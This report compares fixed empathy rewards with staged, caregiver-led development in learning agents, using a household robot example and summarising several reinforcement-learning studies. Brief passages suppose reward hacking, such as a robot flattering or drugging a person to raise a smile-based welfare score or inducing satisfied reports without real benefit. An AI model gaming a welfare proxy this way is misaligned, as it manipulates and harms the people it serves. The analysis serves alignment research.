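# Growing empathy in stages or rewarding it directly in artificial agents

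## What is being compared

Artificial empathy is the capacity of a robot or software agent to register how someone else is faring and act differently because of it. Engineers can build it into a learning agent in two broad ways. With a *fixed empathy reward*, the agent's reward includes a term for the other's apparent welfare throughout training. Apparent welfare is what the agent can observe or infer about how someone is doing, such as a smile or a rating, rather than how that person really is. With *developmental staging*, experience, learning rates or rewards change in a planned order during training, modeled on childhood. A third view, the compact-value-generator hypothesis, is that a few innate drives plus general learning in a social world produce most of what people value.

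The disagreement is largely about facts: whether early experience has effects that later experience cannot undo, whether an agent needs states of its own before its concept of "she is in pain" tracks anybody's pain (the problem of *grounding*), and whether raising an agent in stages protects against *reward hacking* (getting high reward in a way the designer did not intend). Most real training set-ups mix the approaches, so this report follows one example throughout, a household robot that cleans, fetches things and recharges itself, and that lives with one person, Ruth.

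### Reward, value and exploration

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, a number it receives at each step. A clean floor might bring the robot 1 and a flat battery −5. The agent aims for the highest total over time, so most such agents also learn a *value function*, an estimate of how much future reward a situation or action will bring. The charging dock gives no reward itself, but a robot with a low battery learns to value it highly because of what follows. The designer sets the reward and the agent learns the values, so two robots with identical rewards can pursue different things. The agent also has to *explore*, because a robot that has settled on one passable way of spending the afternoon may never discover that fetching Ruth's glasses brings more reward.

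### Knowing, feeling and caring

Suppose a robot is with Ruth when she burns her hand on a pan. If the robot registers that she is in pain, it has *cognitive empathy*. If its own state changes because hers did, it has *affective empathy*. *Sympathy* is concern for her, aimed at making things better for her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy* entry gives reasons to keep these apart. The term "cognitive empathy" can mislead because it often covers any knowledge of another's state, including an inference from a textbook. Sympathy does not require a shared feeling or always follow from one. People overwhelmed by another's suffering may end up in personal distress, which is about themselves, and a robot in that state could relieve its distress by leaving the kitchen without helping Ruth.

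Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, tested the difference between knowing another agent's state and feeling it in a small game. One agent has food and can eat it or pass it to a partner that cannot reach any. Each agent is rewarded for keeping its own energy near a set level. The first agent hardly ever passed food when it could see the partner's energy but its reward did not depend on it. It did feed the partner when half of the partner's shortfall counted as its own, but it gave too much if it could not see the partner's state. Only the agent with both kinds of empathy passed food selectively, when the partner's energy was low. *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation* (2026) reports the same difference in a one-step task and a multi-step rescue task.

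In the simplest game, this is nearly true by construction. Passing food left the agent worse off and the partner could not return the favor, so information about the partner did not affect reward. Yoshida and Man's larger version is more informative because either agent could collapse and need the other to feed it. Helping might therefore have benefited the helper, but observation alone still did not lead to any helping.

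### The reward formula

The fixed empathy reward, in its plainest form, is

*r* = (1 − *b*) × *r*<sub>own</sub> + *b* × *Ŵ*

Here *r* is the reward the agent learns from at each step, and *r*<sub>own</sub> is the reward it would get if it were alone, for things like clean floors and a charged battery. *Ŵ* is the agent's estimate of Ruth's welfare, since her actual welfare does not appear in the formula. The weight *b* runs from 0, where Ruth's estimated welfare has no effect on the reward, to 1, where it is all that counts.

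Suppose Ruth is napping. Vacuuming now gives the robot a reward of 1 and an estimated welfare of 0.2, while waiting gives it a reward of 0.2 and an estimated welfare of 0.9. When *b* is 0.3, vacuuming scores 0.76 and waiting scores 0.41, so the robot vacuums. When *b* is 0.6, vacuuming scores 0.52 and waiting scores 0.62, so it waits. The robot switches from vacuuming to waiting at a *b* of about 0.53.

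Published versions differ more in notation than in substance. Many add a weighted social term to the agent's own reward instead of averaging the two, but only the ratio *b*/(1 − *b*) affects the agent's preferences, so Yoshida and Man's weight of one half corresponds to *b* = 1/3. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) uses a "selfishness" weight that runs the other way, with 1 for an agent that ignores others. It also mixes learned values, whereas the formula above mixes rewards. In the paper's battery-collecting game, a robot with selfishness 0.5 shared most evenly with a simulated human, while one with selfishness 0.25 ended up with fewer batteries than the human.

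In the last term, *Ŵ* estimates how Ruth is doing, and *b* sets how much the robot cares about the result. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) calls these two parts cognitive and motivational. Its agents never see each other's rewards. Each one learns a model of its own reward and applies it to what it sees the others do, to estimate what it would have earned in their place. This recovers the other agent's reward if both value the same things. If the robot used this method but valued different things from Ruth, *Ŵ* would reflect its own preferences instead of hers, and raising *b* would make it pursue the wrong goal more strongly.

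"Fixed" means that the rule, including *b* and the method for computing *Ŵ*, stays the same, although the estimate itself can improve with practice. Even this distinction is blurry, because one method strictly includes a short developmental stage. Mohamed and colleagues switch the social term off at the start of training, until the reward model has had time to learn something.

### The three ingredients of staging

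Developmental staging usually arrives as a package, but its parts are separable.

An *ordered curriculum* is a plan for which experience comes first. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Narvekar, Peng and colleagues, 2020) defines it formally as a graph in which each node is a set of experiences and the arrows show the order in which the agent must train on them. Its example is Quick Chess, which starts children on a small board with only pawns, then adds the king, and works up to the full game. The robot would similarly meet Ruth laughing or crying in plain view before it meets Ruth being polite. The definition also allows successive tasks to have different rewards, so training described as a "curriculum" in this literature may or may not keep the reward fixed.

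A *critical period* is a stretch of training in which certain experience has lasting effects that later experience cannot fully produce or undo. A designer can aim for one by lowering the learning rate as the robot ages. The learning rate sets how far each new experience shifts the network, so Ruth's first month would shape the robot more than her tenth. *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (Achille, Rovere and Soatto, 2017) also found critical periods in image classifiers trained at a constant rate, and *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) traces them to the depth of the network and the structure of its data. Holding the learning rate constant therefore does not rule out a critical period.

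*Caregiver scaffolding* is help from a more capable partner who simplifies tasks, mirrors and labels states, gives feedback and then withdraws. Pea (2004), in *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and Related Theoretical Concepts*, traces the term to a 1976 article by Wood, Bruner and Ross about a tutor helping a child build a wooden pyramid puzzle. The withdrawal is essential; Pea remarks that a parent who kept up the structure after the child could manage alone would seem strange. *Scaffolding Principles (by Bruner and his colleagues)* lists what the tutor does:

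- win the child's interest in the task
- cut the number of steps
- keep the child on the goal
- mark where the attempt departs from the ideal
- control frustration
- demonstrate an idealized version

*Towards Artificial Empathy* (Asada, 2014) proposes that robots acquire empathy in an order modelled on infant development. For emotions, a caregiver copies or exaggerates the robot's facial expression, and the robot learns to pair the expression it sees with its own internal state at the time. *Less is More* (2025), a review of robot learning, describes a simulated caregiver that accepted vague pointing at first and became stricter with each success. The learner converged faster than one whose caregiver was strict from the start.

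Any of the three can occur without the others. Ruth could label her moods for a robot that learns at a constant rate from days in random order. But they interact. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) varied when a second body of data entered a language model's training and when the learning rate began to fall. Across 19 sweeps, the best combinations let the rate fall only after the new data had come in. A lesson that arrives once the rate is low may have little effect, so a test of "curriculum" that ignores the learning rate can favor the curriculum or count against it for that reason alone.

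### Four upbringings for one robot

The choice between the two approaches is not binary, because whether the reward changes and whether the experience has an order are independent questions.

| | Shuffled experience | Ordered experience |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reward | *b* stays at 0.5. Ruth's quiet breakfasts, her bad phone calls and the week after her fall reach the robot in random order. | *b* stays at 0.5. The robot meets Ruth in obvious joy or distress first, then Ruth tired, and last of all Ruth saying she is fine when she isn't. |
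| Changing reward | *b* climbs from 0.1 to 0.5 over training, while the days with Ruth come in random order. | *b* climbs from 0.1 to 0.5 as Ruth's moods become harder to read. |

(Shuffling a real woman's life takes a simulator or a stock of recordings.)

A human child plausibly belongs in the top right. Hunger, discomfort and any innate social drives stay much the same through childhood, except at puberty, while parents and a growing body impose a rough order on experience. If so, childhood is a precedent for ordering experience and a much weaker one for changing the reward on a timetable. Someone can also consistently hold that a fixed empathy reward is correct and that staging matters.

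The top row is the cleanest comparison, because both robots have the same reward and, in a well-run test, the same days with Ruth. Any difference in what they end up pursuing is *path dependence*, an effect of the order of training rather than its total content. For very simple agents, which store a separate value for every situation and action, it has been proved that order eventually stops mattering if the agent tries every action in every situation often enough and its learning rate shrinks suitably. Deep networks with limited training time and patchy exploration have no such guarantee, so staging could affect what they learn.

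The table leaves out the learning rate and the caregiver. Including each as present or absent would expand it from four cells to sixteen. An experiment that compares "staged" with "fixed" while changing all of these factors at once cannot show which one mattered.

### Robustness and generality as measurements

Advocates of staging say it adds robustness or generality, and both claims need to be quantified. For example, two robots might help Ruth equally often on ordinary days, say on 90 of every 100 occasions when she needs help.

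*Robustness* is how much of that survives pressure, temptation or further training. The experimenter can run the robot's battery low, offer it a large reward of its own for ignoring her, or keep training it with *b* set to zero and count the steps until helping has halved. If the staged robot drops from 90 to 80 and the other drops from 90 to 60 under the same pressure, staging has added 20 points of robustness against that pressure, though perhaps none against another.

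*Generality* is how far the robot's helping extends to new individuals and situations without extra training. For example, Ruth's neighbour, whose face is hard to read, might come to stay, or the power might fail. The score is again the share of needs the robot meets, and it should cover the worst-served newcomer as well as the average. In one of Mohamed and colleagues' games, the group that gathered the most apples (1,530) left its poorest member with nothing.

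A robot can do well on one measure and badly on the other. It might fetch Ruth's glasses despite any temptation but never fetch the neighbour's. Neither measure should use *Ŵ* to score the robot, because one that has learned to produce smiles would then count as helpful. In simulation, the experimenter can instead read the other's true state directly.

Learning speed is a separate matter from resistance to temptation. The standard measures that Narvekar and colleagues describe are time to reach a performance threshold, final performance, initial advantage on the target task, and total reward while learning. A curriculum could improve all four without making the robot any harder to tempt.

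### A fair comparison

The agents being compared must have the same total experience. Narvekar and colleagues distinguish *weak transfer*, which ignores the time an agent spends on earlier tasks, from *strong transfer*, which counts it. If a staged robot starts with six months of easy days, the robot it is compared with should get six extra months of ordinary days.

A fair comparison must match the content of the training as well as the amount. *Language Exposure Matters* (2026) kept both the same. One language model trained on 100 million tokens (word fragments) of Dutch, English and Chinese in random order, while another trained on 40 million tokens of Dutch first and then the remaining 60 million as an even mixture. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) shows why the content needs to match. In one experiment, researchers took the text that a language model had seen up to its best point under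 an easy-to-hard curriculum, shuffled it and retrained. The shuffled version beat ordinary random training and the ordered version did better still, so the curriculum's gain came partly from which text it had selected and partly from the order.

Ordering the training material has helped less consistently elsewhere. Wu (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, tested thousands of orderings on standard benchmarks and found that random order did as well as easy-to-hard or better, as long as the training set grew over time in the same way. Easy-to-hard order did help when training time was short or the data noisy. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) reports similarly mixed results from the BabyLM challenge, a contest to train language models on small amounts of text. Hand-arranged sequences brought no consistent improvement, but sequences based on the model's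 own responses had substantial effects. If a robot trained in stages does no better than one rewarded directly, the order of its stages may have been badly chosen.

In reinforcement learning, unlike with text, the robot's own behaviour determines what it sees next, so two robots with the same schedule will have different days with Ruth. Experimenters can match the number of steps and the range of situations, but not every moment. They also have to control for any changes in the reward. A *b* that climbs steadily from 0.1 to 0.5 averages 0.3, so the staged robot has to be compared with robots trained at a constant 0.3 and at a constant 0.5.

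The caregiver's role is the easiest part of the comparison to get wrong. Each time Ruth says "I'm upset, and it's because of the noise", she gives the robot a correct label that a second robot, which sees only her face, never receives. If the first robot then reads her better, the labels may be the whole explanation. To control for this, researchers can give the second robot the same statements, paired with recordings of the same moments, but without Ruth adjusting her help to its progress. Any remaining advantage would come from the timing and tailoring of the help, which is what scaffolding is supposed to contribute.

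The designer supplies information as well. Narvekar and colleagues note that the time, effort and prior knowledge that go into a hand-made curriculum are hard to assess, and that most studies don't count the resources used to generate a curriculum automatically either. If a designer spends six months working out which of Ruth's moods the robot should encounter first, the comparison should allow six months for tuning *b* and *Ŵ* in its rival.

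## The case for rewarding others' welfare directly

A designer who rewards the robot for Ruth's welfare has to get two things right, the weight *b* and the estimate *Ŵ*. Both fit on one line, so colleagues can read it, argue about it, change a number and train again. An upbringing is much harder to inspect because its effects build up over months of experience, and the only way to find out what the robot ended up pursuing is to raise it and test it. A written reward also needs no caregiver. It works from the first step and in a thousand simulated homes at once, whereas Ruth can sit with only one robot at a time.

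The best argument for rewarding others' welfare directly concerns very capable agents. If the reward is explicit, a designer can work out which behavior would score highest, even for a robot far more resourceful than the designer. If the welfare measure *Ŵ* counts smiles, for example, high-scoring behavior includes telling good jokes, flattering people and perhaps drugging them, so the designer can see the flaw before building the robot. Nobody knows how to do the same calculation for an agent that develops empathy in stages.

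Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed something along these lines in August 2025. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, reported a talk in which Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, recommended giving AI "maternal instincts". According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, LeCun called this a simplified version of his own plan to wire AI systems so that they can act only toward set goals and within guardrails. These guardrails include subservience to humans, empathy, and more specific rules, such as not swinging an arm around when people are nearby. LeCun compares them to the drives that evolution built into animals.

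LeCun's 2022 design puts such drives in a hard-wired "intrinsic cost" module, which scores both the present situation and predicted future ones. One suggested term makes the agent feel good when it perceives joy in nearby humans. Byrnes quotes that passage in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* and argues that the hard part, writing a term that detects joy and produces kindness, remains unsolved.

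### Working out the behavior in advance

The food-sharing game described earlier is small enough to test this kind of forecast. It first appeared in Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*. Each agent's energy is either High or Low. At every step the agent with the food, the Possessor, eats or passes. An agent with High energy that gets no food has a one-in-ten chance of dropping to Low, and an agent with Low energy stays there until it eats. A quantity called the drive, *D*, measures the shortfall. It is about 3.00 when energy is Low and 0.05 when energy is High, and the Possessor's reward is the amount by which its drive falls from one step to the next. Coupling the two agents changes the drive to

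*D* = *D*<sub>possessor</sub> + *w* × *D*<sub>partner</sub>

with *w* set to 0.5.

To forecast what a coupled Possessor will do, treat the gap between Low and High as one unit and look one step ahead:

- If only the partner is Low, passing is worth *w* and costs the Possessor a one-in-ten risk, or 0.1. It passes if *w* is above 0.1.
- If both are Low, eating is worth 1 and passing is worth *w*, so it eats first.
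- If both are High, eating is worth 0.1 and passing is worth 0.1 × *w*, so it eats.

At *w* = 0.5, the Possessor should look after itself first and feed its partner whenever the partner runs low. At *w* = 0, it should never pass food. Above 1, it would feed a hungry partner while going hungry itself. A designer would want to know this before choosing *w*.

The trained agents described earlier, from 20 runs per condition, behaved much as this predicts. The same reasoning explains why coupled Possessors that could not see their partner's state overfed it. They could tell when their own energy was Low, but when it was High, they could not distinguish a hungry partner from a well-fed one.

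The second environment is a row of five positions with the partner stuck at one end and the food at the other, so the Possessor has to fetch food and carry it to the partner. Each agent loses 0.003 units of energy per step, a meal restores 0.1, and the episode ends when either agent's energy is more than 1 unit from its set point. A partner that starts at the set point and never eats will last about 333 steps. In Yoshida and Man's 2025 tests, where the Possessor had to infer the partner's energy from an outward display, pairs lasted only about 350 steps when the Possessor observed the partner without being coupled to it. With coupling alone, they averaged 2,147 steps. With both, they averaged 2,625 steps when the Possessor received the raw display and 2,812 when it received its own estimate of the partner's energy.

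The third environment is the larger version mentioned earlier, an open field where both agents can find food. Each has an accident about once in 2,000 steps that leaves it unable to move until the other feeds it. Although either agent could collapse this way, only coupled agents learned to help.

The result depends partly on how the reward is defined. It tracks changes in drive, so a Possessor that stays well fed earns about zero per step and loses nothing when its partner's collapse ends the episode. If the Possessor had earned a point for every step, keeping its partner alive would have increased its total reward even without coupling. So the experiments show that seeing another's need does not produce help when the other's fate does not affect the observer's own reward, but they don't rule out self-interested help. A robot that relied on Ruth to pay the electricity bill would have a reason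 to keep her well even with *b* at zero, though only as long as she paid it.

In the 2024 experiments, the simulator gave the agent its partner's true energy level, and the paper lists more realistic forms of empathy as future work. A household robot has no such readout for Ruth, so the designer needs another source for *Ŵ*.

### Trading places

Bussmann and colleagues' Empathic DQN, from 2019, uses the robot's own experience as that source. A DQN, or deep Q-network, is a neural network that estimates how much future reward each available action will bring. The robot has two of them, a selfish network for its own prospects and a mixed network that also takes the other agent into account. Each step of training goes roughly like this:

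1. The robot takes the action that the mixed network rates highest, apart from some random moves for exploration.
2. It observes its own reward and updates the selfish network.
3. It constructs an imaginary version of the new situation in which it and the other agent have traded places.
4. It uses the selfish network to estimate how much reward it could expect from there.
5. It adjusts the mixed network toward a weighted average of its real prospects and the imagined ones.

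The target for the mixed network is

*β* × (*r* + *γ* × *V*(*s*′)) + (1 − *β*) × *γ* × *V*(*s*′<sub>swap</sub>)

where *r* is the robot's own reward, *s*′ is the new situation, *s*′<sub>swap</sub> is the same situation with the places traded, and *V* is the selfish network's value for the best action available. The discount factor *γ* makes later rewards count for less. The selfishness weight *β* plays the part of 1 − *b*.

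The first test put the robot in a small room with a cat that wandered at random. The robot earned a reward of 1 for each step it stayed operative, up to 500 steps. In a collision, whichever of the two had been above or to the right harmed the other. The episode ended if the robot was harmed, but if the cat was harmed, it only left the room.

For example, suppose the robot expects a future reward of 50 if it runs into the cat and 48 if it goes around. It values the cat's position from its own experience, without being told what cats dislike. Being hit has always ended its own rewards, so it values that position at 0 after a collision and at 45 otherwise. Ignoring the discount, a fully selfish robot runs into the cat because 50 is more than 48. At *β* = 0.5, the collision scores 25 and the detour 46.5, so the robot goes around.

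In averages over five runs per setting, less selfish robots harmed the cat less often. They also learned more slowly and survived for fewer steps, although they eventually found ways to survive without hurting it. The cat was the only danger in the room, so a robot that got rid of it was safe from then on.

Bussmann and colleagues compared these robots with an ordinary DQN that lost 100 points for harming the cat, and the penalty also reduced the harm. The swap's supposed advantage is that it covers harms the designer forgot to list, but the experiment could not test this because the room had only one possible harm.

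In the second test, a robot and a randomly moving human collected nine batteries. Each collector's first battery was worth 1, and each one after that was worth 0.1 less. A robot that took all nine would get 5.4 and leave the human nothing. A five-to-four split gives 4.0 and 3.4, which is fairer and raises the total to 7.4. In this test, the comparison robot's reward was multiplied by an equality score, which is twice the smaller share divided by the total. That score is 0 for the first outcome and 0.92 for the second. Empathic DQN was never given an equality score, but its results were most even at a selfishness of 0.5.

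Both tests suit the method because each robot shares the relevant preference with its neighbor. Bussmann and colleagues point out that a robot may find it rewarding to plug itself into a wall while a cat would not, and that two people can disagree about whether a food is delicious or disgusting. The experiments also gave the robot the swapped view even when the cat was out of sight.

Another problem is that the selfish network learns only from experience in a room with an aimless cat. When the robot imagines being the cat, it therefore imagines itself next to another aimless cat rather than a robot with somewhere to go. As a result, the robot may underestimate how dangerous it is to the cat.

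### Inferring what the other wants

Senadeera, Karimpanal and colleagues (2022), in *Sympathy-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, objected that Empathic DQN assumes the other agent has the same goals as the learner. Their agent instead watches what the other does and works backward to a reward that would explain it, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. It then averages that inferred reward with its own, as in the formula for *r* given earlier, except that the weight changes with the situation:

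*β* = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*cρ*</sup>)

The term *ρ* is positive when an action leaves the other agent with better prospects than the learner and negative when it leaves the other worse off. The constant *c* sets how sharply the weight responds. The learner is therefore most sympathetic toward an agent that is about to fare worse than it does, and more selfish when its own prospects are worse. This still counts as a fixed empathy reward because the weight varies according to a rule that stays the same.

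One test was a version of Pac-Man with a single ghost. Pac-Man got 10 points for a pellet, 100 for winning and 50 for harming the ghost after eating a power pellet, and lost 500 if the ghost caught it. The sympathetic Pac-Man harmed the ghost less often and won more often than the selfish one, perhaps because always avoiding the ghost is a simpler strategy to learn. Sympathy had reduced the survival of the robot with the cat, so how much it hurts an agent evidently depends on the agent's environment. Some constant weights also gave good results, but it was hard to tell beforehand which ones would, which is a problem for a view that relies on choosing *b* in advance.

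In the smallest maze, with *c* = 1, the selfishness weight *β* averaged 0.27 for actions that harmed the ghost and 0.86 for actions that got Pac-Man killed. The second number is too high. If the agent predicts the results of its actions accurately, the definition keeps *ρ* between −1 and 1, so *β* cannot exceed 0.73. The agent had probably not learned to predict its own death very well.

The inferred rewards were stranger. The ghost followed a script, chasing Pac-Man four times out of five and moving at random otherwise. In the smallest maze, the learner inferred from these movements that the ghost lost 290 points for being harmed and 257 for taking an ordinary step.

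In another test, the learner could give up 1 point to open a door and let a second agent reach one of that agent's pellets. It often did, though a selfish learner would have had no reason to. But it also inferred that the second agent disliked seeing the learner eat its own pellets. Raising *c* made the learner more responsive to these inferences, and it finished its own task less often. A household robot could make the same kind of mistake if Ruth kept leaving the room while it vacuumed, because she might hate the noise or might just like the porch.

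Two years later, in *EMOTE*, Senadeera, George and colleagues tried to remove this ambiguity by returning to the learner's own values, without assuming that the two agents want the same things. A network makes the smallest change to the other agent's situation that would lead the learner to act as the other did. The learner then evaluates the altered situation by its own standards. For example, someone who loves chocolate can understand a friend's pleasure in liquorice by imagining the liquorice as chocolate. The method yields a single answer, but only by assuming that everything the other agent values has a counterpart that the learner values about as much.

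### Asking people how they are

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, propose using people's reports of how they feel as reward. They object to the usual practice of having an expert judge an AI's answer before anyone has acted on it. They argue that an assistant would learn more from whether a cake was tasty, how tired a person felt after exercising or how much a headache still hurts. In Ruth's case, the robot would be rewarded when she said an hour later that her head was better, rather than when a rater approved its advice about painkillers.

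The reward Silver and Sutton describe is only partly fixed. The goal of getting good feedback from the user stays the same, but the reward used to pursue it changes. A neural network combines signals from the user and the surroundings into a single number, and the user's satisfaction adjusts that network over time. Silver and Sutton expect this to let people correct a bad reward gradually, before it does much damage. They also expect an agent to notice when it is causing distress and change course, though they add that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

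This would address one of the main weaknesses of a hand-written *Ŵ*: the designer has to foresee what will matter to Ruth. But it also loses some of the direct approach's appeal, because colleagues can't read and argue about a constantly changing network as they could a single line. The top-level goal is still apparent welfare, so a robot that could make Ruth report satisfaction without making her any better off would score well. The paper is a proposal and includes no tests of these ideas.

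In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) came close to rewarding only the other's apparent welfare. They trained a small chat model, Qwen2.5-7B, to comfort simulated users. A second language model, DeepSeek-V3, played each user from a description that included a persona, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After every reply, DeepSeek-V3 reasoned about how the user would feel, updated an emotion score between 0 and 100 and answered in character. The chat model's reward for the conversation was the final score divided by 100, which corresponds to *b* = 1 in the notation used here.

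Training used 500 scenarios, with conversations of up to ten turns. The model's average score on a benchmark of emotional-support conversations rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 82.4 of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which led the benchmark in June 2025. The share of conversations that left the user below 10 fell from 76% to 9%.

DeepSeek-V3 also played the users in the evaluation, so these figures mainly show that the model learned to please upset people as DeepSeek-V3 simulates them. The result still has some value, because the researchers report that the scores track an established psychological questionnaire about relationships. But the skill only partly transferred to everyday small talk, where the model's score rose from 37.8 to 62.1 and 30% of conversations still ended below 10. OpenAI's o3, which had no such training, scored about 17 points lower than the trained model on emotional support and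 about 21 points higher on small talk.

The experiment also shows that the reward alone isn't enough to predict what a model will learn. Wang and colleagues trained some models to write out their thinking before each reply and others to answer directly, using the same emotion score as the reward and the same training algorithm. The models that wrote out their thinking reached 79.2, while those that answered directly reached 61.7 and tended to settle on stock reassurance such as "I'm here for you". The reward determines what a perfect optimizer would do, but real training stops short of that, and where it stops depends on details outside the reward formula.

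No humans took part in the training described in this section. The agents were rewarded for the welfare of a wandering cat, a scripted ghost, agents with an energy level, and a language model playing a role. The results show that a short reward term can produce considerate behavior, but no one has tested whether it would still do so with a person like Ruth, who has moods, secrets and a neighbor.

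### The order hidden in a fixed reward

Several of these methods include a short developmental stage, even though a fixed reward is supposed to make one unnecessary. At the start of training, Empathic DQN's selfish network produces arbitrary numbers, so the value it gives to the cat's position is arbitrary too. Until the robot has learned how bad a collision is for itself, it can't estimate how bad one would be for the cat by imagining itself in the cat's place.

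The training schedule makes this problem harder to see. The robot's moves are all random at first, and the random share falls to 1 in 100 over a million steps, so the mixed network has little influence on behavior while the selfish network is still learning. This has the same effect as a developmental stage, though nobody labeled it one. Mohamed and colleagues create such a stage explicitly by switching the social term off until the reward model has had time to learn. In *EMOTE*, too, the estimate of the other's values settles only as the learner's own values do.

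Yoshida and Man tested how a poor estimate of the partner's state affects how long pairs last. In the five-position world, pairs with both coupling and observation lasted about 2,700 steps when the network that estimates the partner's state was trained, and about 1,150 when it was left untrained. Even with the untrained network, they lasted roughly three times as long as pairs without coupling. The untrained network gave no such benefit in the simpler food-sharing game, and the researchers are not sure why it helped in the five-position world.

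Before it received its first emotion score, the RLVER model had already trained on an enormous amount of human text and learned to follow instructions. Wang and colleagues report that starting from a model like this speeds up learning. They also found that moderately demanding simulated users could produce better results than the most demanding ones, which is roughly what advocates of scaffolding would expect.

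Defenders of the direct approach can reasonably call all this a warm-up. The order follows from the learning problem, takes a line or two of code and needs no caregiver. Nothing in these experiments suggests that the early steps have a permanent effect. That is probably right for a robot and a cat in a small room. But the swap still makes a robot's concern for others depend on what has already happened to it. A robot that had never been damaged, or had no way to register damage, would assign no negative value to Ruth's burned hand, however high its *b*. Someone would have to decide which bumps and burns the robot gets, and when.

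## The case for growing empathy in stages with a caregiver

Minoru Asada, a roboticist at Osaka University, proposed a research program called *affective developmental robotics*. Its central design question is which experiences a robot should have, and in what order. Asada wants to build robots that acquire empathy roughly as children do, and to use them to test theories about children. These two aims can conflict. For example, a robot that reproduces a toddler's mistakes would be more useful to a psychologist than to Ruth.

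Asada complains that designers usually specify how a robot should show empathy in one context, and that the result is hard to extend to others. One example is WE-4RII, a humanoid robot with a very expressive face and a built-in model of moods and instincts. People respond to its expressions, but engineers wrote almost all of its behavior, which leaves it little room to learn to share anyone's feelings. Asada, Nagai and Ishihara had already suggested in *Why Not Artificial Sympathy?* (2012) that designers specify as little as possible and let the robot learn the rest from its surroundings and the people in them.

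This complaint is stronger against scripted behavior than against a fixed empathy reward. A designer who scripts the response to a burned hand needs another script for a bad phone call, whereas a reward for Ruth's welfare covers both and leaves the robot to learn what helps. But the problem returns if the designer also writes *Ŵ* by hand, because a smile detector tuned on Ruth at breakfast, for example, may misread her at a funeral.

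### From matching to choosing whom to match

Asada's sequence begins with emotional contagion, which is catching a feeling without knowing where it came from. In one experiment he cites, a mouse watched another mouse receive electric shocks paired with a tone. The observer later froze at the tone, although it had never felt a shock. Emotional empathy (called affective empathy in this report) and cognitive empathy come next, and both require the learner to tell its own state from someone else's. In sympathy and compassion, the learner recognizes another's distress but responds with a different feeling. The sequence ends with envy and schadenfreude (pleasure at another's misfortune), where the learner's feeling is the opposite of the other's.

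The learner moves along this path as it develops a sense of self, in three stages that blend into one another. The same basic mechanism, which Asada calls entrainment, operates in all three. Entrainment means falling into rhythm with something else.

In the first stage, the learner synchronizes with objects by beating, knocking and reaching. When the match is perfect, their movements are in phase. A caregiver may already be playing with the learner, but the learner has no representation of another person yet. It learns to match and predict a rhythm, which it will later need for contagion.

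In the second stage, the learner begins to synchronize with the caregiver. She starts the synchrony, often with exaggerated speech and movements. At first the learner treats her actions as its own, partly because its senses are too immature to separate them. Then she helps less, and their actions stop being synchronized. They begin to take turns, for example by passing a ball, which puts them half a cycle out of phase and requires the learner to hold still while she acts. Asada places contagion, both kinds of empathy and the beginnings of sympathy in this stage. Contagion is simple synchrony, empathy is more complicated synchrony, and sympathy requires the learner to inhibit synchrony.

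In the third stage, the caregiver becomes one partner among several, and the learner switches between them. When one person leaves the room or another becomes more interesting, the learner has to drop one person's rhythm and pick up another's. It also learns to swap roles, such as thrower and catcher, and to pretend that a toy is a phone. Asada expects the extra control to bring more active sympathy, the ability to view one's own feelings from outside, and finally envy and schadenfreude.

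Caregivers usually withdraw help because the learner can manage the task alone, but Asada's account suggests that withdrawing it also helps a robot distinguish itself from its caregiver. If the caregiver guides the robot's arm every time it reaches for a cup, the robot can't learn which part of the movement was hers. When she lets go and the arm misses, the robot gets evidence about where its own control ends. On this view, a robot whose caregiver never stopped helping would be worse at making this distinction, which separates empathy from emotional contagion.

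The account is vaguest about how one stage produces the next. Turn-taking requires inhibition and changing partners requires switching, but Asada expects both to emerge from the earlier stages without an engineer adding them. He gives plausible triggers (sharper senses, less help and a partner who leaves) but no algorithm by which a system that can only synchronize would learn to stop synchronizing.

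### Envy on the same path

Suppose Ruth has fallen out with her neighbor, and the neighbor trips on the stairs. A robot in Asada's third stage first registers the neighbor's pain. Its next feeling depends on whether it counts the neighbor as part of its group. Asada treats a group as an extended self whose members synchronize with each other but not with outsiders, and he expects hostile feelings to emerge if two groups compete. In the reward formula's notation, such hostility would make the robot's *b* for the neighbor negative.

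The emotional control that makes schadenfreude possible also makes sympathy useful. Asada, Nagai and Ishihara point out that doctors who can treat strangers calmly often struggle to operate on their own children. (They called this shared feeling "sympathy" in 2012, and Asada later changed the terminology.) A robot that caught Ruth's panic would need the same detachment to fetch the first-aid kit. So a designer can't get rid of envy and schadenfreude simply by leaving out the control they depend on, and something else has to determine how the robot uses that control.

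The sequence also explains how a robot might come to share feelings and regulate them, but not why it would act for anyone's benefit. In the food-sharing game, agents helped because a partner's hunger was part of their own drive. Asada's account has no equivalent component. He says that researchers have yet to investigate closely how empathy relates to intrinsic motivation, and he leaves open whether a designer should build that motivation in explicitly. A robot that completed all three stages might still need something much like a reward for Ruth's welfare.

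### What the component studies did

Asada supports the model with studies of individual steps. The most relevant one for staging is by Nagai, Kawai and Asada, who gave a robot blurry vision and gradually sharpened it while the robot learned how its movements related to what it saw. Early on, the robot couldn't distinguish its own actions from another's, so it linked both to the same motor commands. The link remained after its vision improved enough to tell the two apart, and the robot could use it to imitate what it saw others do. This is a good example of an early limitation having a lasting benefit, though the robot learned imitation rather than empathy. Asada counts it toward empathy because he thinks the two develop in parallel.

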